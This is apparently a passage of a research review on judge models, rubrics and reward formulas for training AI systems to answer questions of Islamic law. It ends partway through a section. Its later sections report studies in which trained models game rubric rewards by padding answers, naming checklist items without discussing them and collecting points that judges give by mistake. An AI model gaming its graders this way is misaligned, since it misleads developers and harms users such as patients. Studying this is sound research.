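*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons came closer than absolute ratings to human scores of research papers, but the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for where each method placed its scores on the scale. The comparisons hadn't put the papers in a better order. Developers whose raters give nearly everything a 6 or a 7 might therefore do as well by recalibrating the scale as by switching to comparisons.

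The main argument against direct comparisons is that they give style more influence. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers, rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and had four judge models evaluate the pairs again. The preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judges scored each answer separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

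Some of that stability might come from coarse scores, since a judge that gives most answers the same mark has little room to change its scores. But in another test, where the more assertive answer broke some of its formatting instructions, two larger judges still ranked the better answer higher when they scored each answer separately, but became much less accurate when they compared the answers directly. The models are old and the task was simple, but checking an answer against explicit instructions is much like checking a ruling against a key.

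*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judge models giving separate scores can also be biased by order, in this case the order in which a rubric lists its score options. Averaging over about three random orders brought most of the available improvement.

Developers should probably use absolute marks for citations and fidelity, where an answer key or a source settles most questions. Comparisons are more useful for reasoning, when two answers have the same mark but a jurist thinks one explains the law better. Developers still need the absolute marks, since the better of two answers may be wrong.

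### When scores and verdicts disagree

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* compared essays side by side and also scored them one at a time, on the same 50 topics. The side-by-side comparisons favoured GPT-4o on tone but Ansari AI on accuracy, by 42 topics to eight. In the individual scores, GPT-4o led on accuracy, by 3.93 to 3.68 out of 5.

The scores and verdicts also conflicted on criteria other than accuracy. GPT-4o had slightly higher average scores for structure, clarity and originality, but Ansari AI won 41 of the 50 verdicts on clarity and structure and 31 on depth and originality. One of the two methods seems to have favoured one system across the criteria.

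Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gap in accuracy scores than for the verdicts. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across essays, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.16, so a gap of 0.25 could be noise, though GPT-4o's lead in all five subject areas makes that a bit less likely. The verdicts split 42 to 8, which is much too uneven to be a series of coin flips.

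Both results could also be right, because a verdict doesn't show how large the winner's lead was. Across 50 topics, an average gap of 0.25 points adds up to 12.5 points. If Ansari AI's 42 wins were all too narrow to affect the scores, GPT-4o would have needed an average lead of about 1.6 points on the other eight topics. That is possible on a five-point scale, but large for two systems with such similar averages.

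The two methods may also have measured different things. The study sometimes calls the scored criterion "Islamic Consistency & Appropriateness", so GPT-4o's better tone could have raised its mark for accuracy. The scorer, o3, is also from GPT-4o's developer. The verdicts came from showing all three essays at once, with Fanar's as the third. Tripathi and colleagues found that changing a third answer reversed a judge model's preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. The study mentions a blind protocol but doesn't describe it or report rotating the order of the essays. A fixed order could have helped Ansari AI on three qualities, though it could hardly explain why GPT-4o won on tone.

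*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, reports a similar conflict. Two judges' separate scores for the richness of an answer's content correlated only weakly (0.14 and 0.10) with their direct comparisons of the same items.

Fifty prompts and a model as judge are enough to show that Fanar's essays were the worst, since both methods ranked them last by a wide margin. The evaluation also found specific errors that a person can check, such as a wrong verse number. It can't show whether GPT-4o or Ansari AI is more accurate. Jurists could settle that by listing the errors in each pair of essays without knowing which system wrote which. The evaluation also reveals little about fidelity to a school of law, because only about ten of the topics concerned law and the prompts asked for general essays.

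### Blind comparisons of AI and human answers

Ordinary users seem to like AI answers on religion when they can't see who wrote them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of AI-Generated Guidance* (Al-Turki, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Alam and colleagues in which users preferred AI-generated religious answers 81% of the time, despite saying they trusted scholars. But experts found major problems with the answers' quality.

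Users and experts may even rank the same answers in opposite orders. In *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), 60 Muslim Americans put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated the replies, and four experts in Islamic scholarship rated the same replies. The experts' accuracy ratings fell from 92% for neutral questions to 53% for questions that expressed distress, such as one from a person with incontinence who feared that God was angry. But users rated the replies to these questions highest. Alam and colleagues conclude that warmth and reassurance hid errors of law. This part of the study wasn't blind, since the users knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

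A later blind comparison tested whether a distressed tone in the question makes the answer worse. Experts saw pairs of answers to 66 questions, one written in reply to the original wording and one to a neutral version. They were not told that the wording had varied.

The largest blind test with legal experts concerns American contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 law professors write answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. The professors then made 2,918 choices between unlabelled answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. Two AI systems won about 75% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the answers written by professors.

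Salinas and colleagues tried to find out how much of this was style. They measured features such as length, structure and confident tone and used them to predict the winners. Longer answers won more often, but the AI systems did better than the measured features together predicted. The rest of their advantage may well come from better content, but nobody edited the answers to test this directly, so it could also come from stylistic qualities that the word counts and readability formula didn't capture.

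The professors chose on overall quality and could not call a tie. Their choices therefore have the weakness of any holistic score, even though the comparison was blind. A version for religious law would have jurists compare a model's answer with a mufti's on sources, ruling and reasoning separately. No published study appears to have done this.

### Writing the reason before the score

A justification should make the jurist look at the answer again before she marks it. A blank comment box won't do that, because she can fill it with "well argued". The form should ask for three specific things and open the score box only when she has entered them. This is how a jurist might mark Answer C for reasoning:

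| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | "because touching your wife arouses desire" |
| Rule | In the Shafi'i school, skin contact breaks ablution, with or without desire |
| What would change the score | Giving skin contact as the cause would raise it to 7/7 |
| Score | 4/7 |

If the fault is an omission, the jurist quotes the sentence where the missing condition belongs. The third field is useful because the developer can test it. An editor makes the change the jurist named, and another jurist scores the new version. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

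Evidence that quoting helps comes from web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments from crowd workers on whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had to copy out a passage supporting their rating gave more reliable ratings and, once they were used to the task, took hardly any longer. But judging relevance is much easier than judging a legal argument, and jurists may already read more carefully than crowd workers.

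*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and concludes that expecting to give reasons for a judgment makes people think more carefully only under some conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. People who know the audience's views tend to agree with them, and people who learn about the review only after deciding tend to defend their decision. Expecting to give reasons can also make people give more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they try to use all the information they are given.

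A developer should therefore tell jurists about the audit before they see any answers, but not say who will do it. If jurists know that the auditor favours moving between schools, for example, some may judge Answer A more leniently.

### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

In one experiment, asking people for reasons made their judgments worse. For *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words and then change their opinions to fit them.

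Later work suggests that the effect depends on the task. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found that basketball fans predicted results less accurately after analysing their reasons. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons worsened people's judgments of how much others would like advertisements, but improved their estimates on factual questions they could work out step by step.

Checking whether an answer states the Shafi'i rule is more like answering the factual questions, so written reasons should help more than they hurt. Judging register is more like rating jam. A reader from the asker's community may sense at once that an answer is stiff or disrespectful but struggle to say why, and the reason she gives may be a poor one. Raters should probably tick the four register items without explaining their choices in writing.

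Legal reasoning lies between the two. A jurist may see that an argument is weak before he can identify the faulty step. If he has to write something immediately, he may pick whatever is easiest to describe, such as the lack of a hadith. He should be able to write "fault not yet located" and return to the answer later.

### How a justification becomes a rationalisation

A rater can decide on a score while reading and then look for a passage to support it. Asking for the reason before the score doesn't prevent this, because she may have decided before she reaches the form. Almost any answer contains passages that could be quoted to justify a high or a low score. A jurist who admired Answer A could truthfully write that it cites Abu Dawud and surveys the disagreement fairly, and then give it a good mark for fidelity.

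Judge models readily write reasons for their verdicts. When the judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues chose the answer with citations, nearly all their explanations mentioned sources or citations, and they often called that answer better supported or more verifiable, even though the other answer in the matched pair had the same substance. The explanations showed what had attracted the judges, but not that the choice was right. Judge models can give false credit even when they explain a verdict at length.

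Some signs that a written justification does not give the real reason for a mark are easy to spot. The quoted passage may have nothing to do with the named rule, or the same sentence may appear on dozens of forms. In comparisons, a judge model may choose the left-hand answer both before and after the two answers are swapped, and give a different reason each time. If a jurist marks down one answer for citing no manual but not another that also cites none, something else probably decided the mark.

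### An audit by a second jurist

The auditor should be a jurist of the same school who doesn't know who gave the mark. Gaben and colleagues set a partial precedent in how they chose judge models for *IslamicTurathBench*. A reviewer trained in Islamic studies examined 20 questions, seeing the source text, the reference answer, the model's response, and every candidate judge's score and explanation side by side. The review found, for example, that GPT-5.2 analysed answers well but was somewhat tolerant of mismatches with the text. When the two judges chosen for the main test differed by more than 0.2, a third model determined the score.

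That reviewer saw the scores from the start, which suits a choice between judges but makes it easy to agree with a confident mark. An audit of jurists could reveal the material in stages:

1. Draw a random tenth of the forms, spread across all the raters.
2. Give the auditor the question, the answer and the key, and have her enter her own score.
3. Show her the rater's three entries without the score. She checks that the passage is in the answer, that the rule belongs to the school and that the passage breaks or follows it as the rater says. She then writes down the score those entries would justify.
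4. Reveal the rater's score.

If the entries justify a 2 and the rater gave a 4, the mark didn't come from those reasons. If the auditor's score moves towards the rater's after step 3, the rater may have noticed something the auditor missed, or may only have been persuasive. Planted answers with known scores help distinguish the two. Short entries also help, because an auditor can be impressed by a rater's learned prose as easily as a rater can by a model's.

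Suppose that a developer has 600 forms and the auditor finds that six of the 60 she reads don't support their scores. The estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. If she had found none, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. With six raters, she would read only ten forms from each, which is too few to judge any one rater. A rater with three or four bad forms should therefore have more forms checked before the developer draws any conclusion.

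A jurist may give the right score but explain it carelessly, so a bad justification doesn't prove that the score is wrong. A different jurist should score the answer again without seeing the first form, because the first jurist has a reason to defend what he wrote.

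## Combining the scores into one reward

Training needs one number for each answer because the software can only make a whole answer more or less likely. It can't make Answer A more likely for its citations and less likely for its ruling. The developer therefore has to combine the four scores that the raters gave separately. If the formula lets classical phrasing make up for a wrong ruling, the model is trained on something much like the old overall mark.

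### Formulas for merging scores

Let each criterion *k* have a score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ₖ. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

This is additive scoring, in which a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Under equal weights, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer that adds a heading and a friendly closing.

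A developer can instead sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If *q*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, then group *j* scores

*G*ⱼ = ∏ *q*ᵢ (over the criteria in the group),

and the reward is

*R* = Σ *W*ⱼ*G*ⱼ / Σ *W*ⱼ,

where *W*ⱼ is the total weight of the criteria in the group.

A gate is a criterion that an answer must meet before the other criteria earn any credit. The developer multiplies the weighted sum by 1 if the answer passes and by 0 if it fails. *CARE* (2026) uses several gates, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero.

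The developer can also leave the merging to a judge model, which reads the whole checklist and then gives the answer one score:

*R* = *J*(question, answer, checklist).

Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read the criteria and then give one holistic score from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This did better overall than their weighted sum, which they say "can be brittle".

### Answers A and B under each rule

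Here are some invented scores for the two answers to the Shafi'i husband:

| | Citations | Fidelity | Reasoning | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (learned, wrong ruling) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Answer B (plain, right ruling) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These scores represent raters who still like ornate language and long lists of texts. A jurist who followed the score sheets strictly would give Answer B full marks on everything and Answer A less than half marks on average, so B would come first even with equal weights. But training uses many thousands of scores, mostly from judge models, and some will look like the ones here.

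| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Value of 0.1 in register, for A and for B | Answer B if the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.35 |
| Fidelity counted twice | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Register's weight cut to 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.006 and 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Legal criteria in one group, register outside it | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.08 |
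| Fidelity gate on equal weights | 0 | 0.60 | 0 and 0.025 | 0 |

In the row for the group, a score of 0.5 or more counts as meeting a criterion.

With equal weights, Answer A scores higher than Answer B even though its ruling is wrong. Any fidelity weight above 1.2 puts B ahead, so counting fidelity twice is enough. Cutting register's weight to 0.2, which matches the ceiling proposed for the register score, also puts B ahead. But a wrong answer with full marks on the other three criteria would still outscore B until the fidelity weight passed 1.6, and the weight would have to exceed 3 for every right ruling to outrank every wrong one.

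If all eight answers in a batch give the same wrong ruling, their fidelity scores are equal, so style can still earn credit however heavily fidelity is weighted. The gate prevents this by giving all eight a reward of zero.

The fidelity gate doesn't reduce the value of style in correct answers. If Answer B's register score rose from 0.3 to 1.0, its reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.78 even if its legal content stayed the same. A developer who uses the gate therefore still needs to give register a low weight.

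Gates also make errors in the answer key more harmful. Suppose the key gives the Hanafi ruling by mistake. Answer B, which is correct, then loses 0.25 under equal weights but its whole reward under the gate. Answer A gets 0.90 under either.

A strict gate can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because when every answer in a batch fails, they all get the same reward. If the model gives the right ruling 20% of the time, this happens in about 17% of batches of eight (0.8⁸). If it is right only 5% of the time, it happens in about 66%.

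The gate's threshold matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models to answer questions about images. Its gate sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If all three legal criteria were essential, Answer B would get zero, because its 0.6 for citations and 0.5 for reasoning both count as partial. If only fidelity were essential, it would keep its 0.60. The system beat ordinary training on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, but it differed in several other ways, so the gain may not come from the gate.

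### Equal weights don't give equal influence

*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, shows that when training compares total rewards within a batch, answers with the same total get the same training signal even if their strengths differ. For example, if Answer B's register score rose from 0.3 to 0.5, its equal-weight reward would be 0.65, and training would treat it the same as Answer A.

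*GDPO* (2026) keeps more of these differences by comparing each criterion with its own batch average and scaling it by its spread in the batch before adding. This helps training distinguish the answers, but it can undo a carefully chosen weight. In a batch of only A and B, scaling makes every difference the same size. Answer A scores higher on citations, reasoning and register, so it beats B by three to two even when fidelity counts twice, whereas the plain weighted sum put B ahead. The effect is less extreme in larger batches, but a developer who uses this method should recheck the order of some known answers after scaling.

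A criterion's influence also depends on how far apart raters score good and bad answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose raters give sound reasoning 0.7 on average and unsound reasoning 0.5, but give 1.0 to a register they like and 0.3 to one they don't. If both criteria have the same weight, register has 3.5 times the influence of reasoning.

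Stretching the scores until every criterion has the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, the share of answer groups that the rewards ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that stretching a small gap also stretches the errors around it. In the invented example, reasoning scores would need stretching by a factor of five, which would also make every disagreement between jurists five times as large. It is probably better to give raters clearer anchors for reasoning and to reduce the weight on register. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

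### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

The most detailed evidence on what additive scoring does in training comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, each with a checklist of typically 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge model checked each answer against every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. Training ran for 300 steps, and the study repeated it three times.

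A different judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with detailed criteria. The model had been trained to raise this kind of score. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

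Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, so a developer who checked only at the end would have missed the best time to stop.

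Two judge models given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on the judge, though, and was only eight points with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. No physician rated these answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had agreed with physicians' verdicts on other HealthBench answers nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65).

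The study found the incentive in the reward before any training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
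| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a model could drop its most important advice, name one more item and end up with a much higher score. The study attributes this to differences in effort. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may earn similar credit, but the reminder is much easier to produce. In religious law, the equivalent would be adding a familiar verse about purity instead of learning the Shafi'i rule.

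Grouping removed the credit for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward very little. One likely reason is that a group that already fails can't lose any more credit.

### What helped, and what didn't

The study then changed one thing at a time. All of these results are for the 4B model, averaged over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
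| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same checklist, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone wasn't the cause. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, and coverage was only 28.4.

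Counting fidelity twice among four criteria gives it 40% of the weight. That is enough to score Answer B above Answer A, but it may not stop a model from finding easier ways to earn credit. The study tripled the weight of critical criteria in its medical checklist, set formatting and duplicate items to zero, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria, 13.5% of the total, ended up with about 38% of the weight, and the model still found easier ways to earn credit. A much heavier weight might have worked better.

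The study's own method, ProRubric, uses the rewritten groups. A language model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short description, and adds a condition that makes an answer fail it. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups, and an answer failed the group on recognising an emergency if it didn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. The judge gives one verdict for each group.

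A short calculation shows how grouping changes the incentive. Put the three legal criteria for religious law in one group with three quarters of the total weight, and suppose that an answer meets each one independently. If the model gets fidelity right 10% of the time and reasoning 50%, then raising its chance of sound citations by 0.1 adds

0.75 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.004

to its expected reward, compared with 0.025 under equal weights. Once it gets fidelity and reasoning right 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.061. Better citations are therefore worth little until the ruling is usually right.

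Even so, the rewritten groups recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and these answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the weighted sum and to 45.8 with the rewritten groups.

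Having one judge read the whole checklist and give a single score worked about as well as the rewritten groups, and did slightly better on the 8B model, where it reached 47.6. Scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results did worse than every other way of combining the same checklist tried in this experiment. This suggests that separating the scores does not by itself make them safer.

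The judge that gave the overall score had read the checklist of criteria, so the result doesn't support going back to overall scores without one. In a study by Gunjal and colleagues, training with a judge that read the checklist gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench than training with a judge that had no checklist. Writing out the criteria seems to help even when nobody adds up separate scores. The medical study didn't test whether a judge with a checklist would still favour a scholarly style, so that question remains open for religious law. A developer who used an overall score as the reward could still score a sample of answers on each criterion, to see which qualities were improving.

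*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the formula causes most of the damage in medicine, but one of its results suggests that a gap in the checklist also matters. Adding a single criterion, requiring the answer to stay on the question and suit the asker, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2. This helped almost as much as changing the formula, and doing both helped more.

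### Science, dialogue and writing

The study repeated the comparison in three other fields. It used four general criteria for these, such as whether an answer dealt with the main request first and left out unhelpful material, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Field | Untrained model | Change with the weighted sum | Change with rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
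| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or having a judge give one overall score worked nearly as well as the rewritten groups. In science, neither method recovered more than about three points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Scientific checklists often require a derivation, which a model can't supply by naming a term. In 195 of 300 cases, naming an item left the reward unchanged. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in every field.

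Writing improved even with the weighted sum, for reasons the study couldn't determine. It is also uncertain whether science really got worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because they were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers in 151 pairs and the trained model's in 15.

A question about ablution before prayer is probably closest to the medical cases, since the asker will act on one decision. A request for the evidence behind a ruling is more like the scientific cases. The comparison is loose because the fields also had different kinds of checklist, averaging 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 in the others. A rubric with four criteria offers fewer easy points, which might make the problem smaller in religious law.

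Grouping also has a drawback when the asker wants breadth. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards covering many findings, the rewritten groups scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. Someone who asks what all four schools hold needs that kind of coverage, so a developer shouldn't use the same groups for every type of question.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Answer A's citations are genuine, but they support a ruling that the husband can't use, and a weighted sum still gives credit for them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as credit given despite an unmet prerequisite. Each criterion's score may be correct by itself, but one criterion shouldn't count unless another is also met.

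Their method marks which criteria depend on which and then reduces the credit instead of removing it. If a criterion has the score *p* and its prerequisite has the score *c*, the adjusted score is

*q* = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)λ).

The factor λ is the share that remains when the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain circumstances.

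If fidelity were a strong prerequisite for the other three criteria, Answer A's scores would fall from 0.9 to 0.18 for citations, from 0.7 to 0.14 for reasoning and from 1.0 to 0.20 for register. Its equal-weight reward would fall from 0.65 to 0.13, while Answer B's would stay at 0.60.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models on medical, writing and legal tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

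| Reward | Average of the three tasks | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 68.4 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Soft prerequisites | 72.6 | 75.2 |

The legal test had only 50 cases, but the order was the same on every task and for both models. Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, probably because a judge's mistake about a prerequisite wiped out credit that the answer deserved. When an answer must meet every criterion, a judge that recognises each satisfied criterion 90% of the time, independently, will pass a perfect answer 73% of the time if there are three criteria and only 43% of the time if there are eight.

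This seems to conflict with the medical study, where strict groups beat the sum. But the judge in that study gave one verdict per group, so separate mistakes had less chance to multiply. Partial credit within each group also worked about as well as pass or fail (36.3 and 36.8), so strictness probably wasn't what helped. The studies also measured success differently. Lv and colleagues scored their models on ordinary rubrics, which give some of the credit that a gate withholds.

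Prerequisites need to be marked carefully. When Lv and colleagues rearranged the links between criteria at random, the average score was slightly lower than with the plain sum. Two annotators checked 180 of the real links and accepted 91.7%, but nobody counted missing links. A simpler option is to write the prerequisite into the criterion itself. Across both models, this raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the full method. The authority check for citations already does this by crediting only sources that the asker's school relies on for the point.

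### Gates for religious law

The following proposals are inferences. The training results come from medicine, science, dialogue, writing and secular law, so a model trained on fatwas may behave differently.

| What the answer does | Proposed effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the asker a ruling that isn't his school's, or omits a condition that reverses the ruling in his case | Zero |
| Passes off a minority view as standard, or lists views without choosing | A fifth of the credit for the other criteria |
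| Bases the ruling on a source that a librarian has confirmed is invented | Zero |
| Gives a faulty reason for the right ruling | A lower reasoning score, but no gate |
| Uses an unsuitable register | A small loss, within the ceiling |
| Says "I don't know" | A fixed reward, outside the gate |

Fidelity is a better gate than reasoning because a rater can check the ruling against a key, while jurists are likely to disagree more about arguments.

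The legal instructions that Lv and colleagues used take the opposite approach. They treat the facts and statutes as prerequisites for the reasoning, let the reasoning support the conclusion, and forbid making the conclusion a prerequisite for any of them. This makes sense for marking a legal case analysis, where a good argument for the wrong result still shows skill. But a good argument for another school's rule doesn't help a man who is about to pray. A developer who wants to train a model in legal argument could use the ungated reasoning score on a separate set of exercises.

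As on the fidelity scale, "I don't know" needs its own reward to discourage guessing. If a right answer earns 0.60, a reward of 0.30 for "I don't know" means that guessing earns more on average only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The strength of the gate should also depend on the key. A hard gate is reasonable for an entry that two jurists have checked independently, but for one that relies on a single jurist, the developer could treat fidelity as a weak prerequisite with λ = 0.6. Answer B would still beat Answer A, by 0.60 to 0.39, and would keep 0.21 if the entry turned out to be wrong. A soft gate also helps early in training, when the model rarely gives the right ruling and a hard gate would give many batches only zeros.

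Testing a formula on a collection of old answers isn't enough. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed how they combined the scores for fixed pairs of answers, and the share of pairs they judged correctly moved by at most 1.7 percentage points from about 73%. They compared weights and hierarchies, not gates. A fixed collection may also contain few answers like A, while a model in training will learn to produce them if they earn a high reward.

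The edits from the medical study are a better test and take almost no effort. The developer takes a few hundred of the model's current answers and makes five versions of each: one with an extra verse that adds nothing to the argument, one with a pious closing, one with another school's ruling, one without the required condition, and one that is only paraphrased. If the verse or the closing raises the reward by more than the paraphrase does, or the wrong ruling barely lowers it, the developer should change the formula before training starts.

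## Whether training on separate scores reduces gaming or moves it

Editing old answers can show that a reward formula has a weakness, but only training shows whether a model learns to exploit it. In experiments, small models usually learned more from explicit criteria than from one overall mark. But they also learned to earn points that the judge model gave by mistake, or gave for things that didn't help the reader. These experiments covered medicine, science and general instructions, not religious law.

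### When criteria beat a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. In each version below, the judge gave every answer a single score from 1 to 10. The versions differed in what the judge read besides the question and the answer.

| What else the judge had read | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
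| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |

The criteria helped, but a reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points separating the first row from the best one. A developer with a good answer key and a simple form may therefore already have most of the benefit.

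The judge gave a single score throughout, so this isn't evidence for separate scores as such. In the main experiments, the same judge supplied the rewards and graded the results, so a model that had only learned to game the judge would also have scored well. Gaming the judge can't easily explain a smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where training with checklists beat training without them by 7% in relative terms.

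Four fixed, general criteria, such as correctness and concision, worked less well than a separate checklist for each question. The four criteria for religious law are also fixed, but their content depends on the answer key for each question.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, scored each checklist item separately. A model wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions. A judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and a program checked the items that code could verify. The weighted average determined which of two answers the trained model should learn to prefer. For comparison, the same judge also scored answers without a checklist, giving either one overall score or an average across four fixed qualities, including helpfulness and honesty.

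| Test | Before training | One overall score | Four fixed qualities | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |

The checklist also did best on a fifth test, FollowBench. One example suggests why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled string 0.

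Gaming also appeared in early runs, where models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist, at full weight, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

### Points that the judge gave by mistake

Benchmark scores can't show how much of a gain is real, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers twice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge model supplied the training rewards. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria but had no influence on training.

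They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, they calculated an exploitation rate:

*E* = Σ *w*ₖ*n*ₖ*j*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

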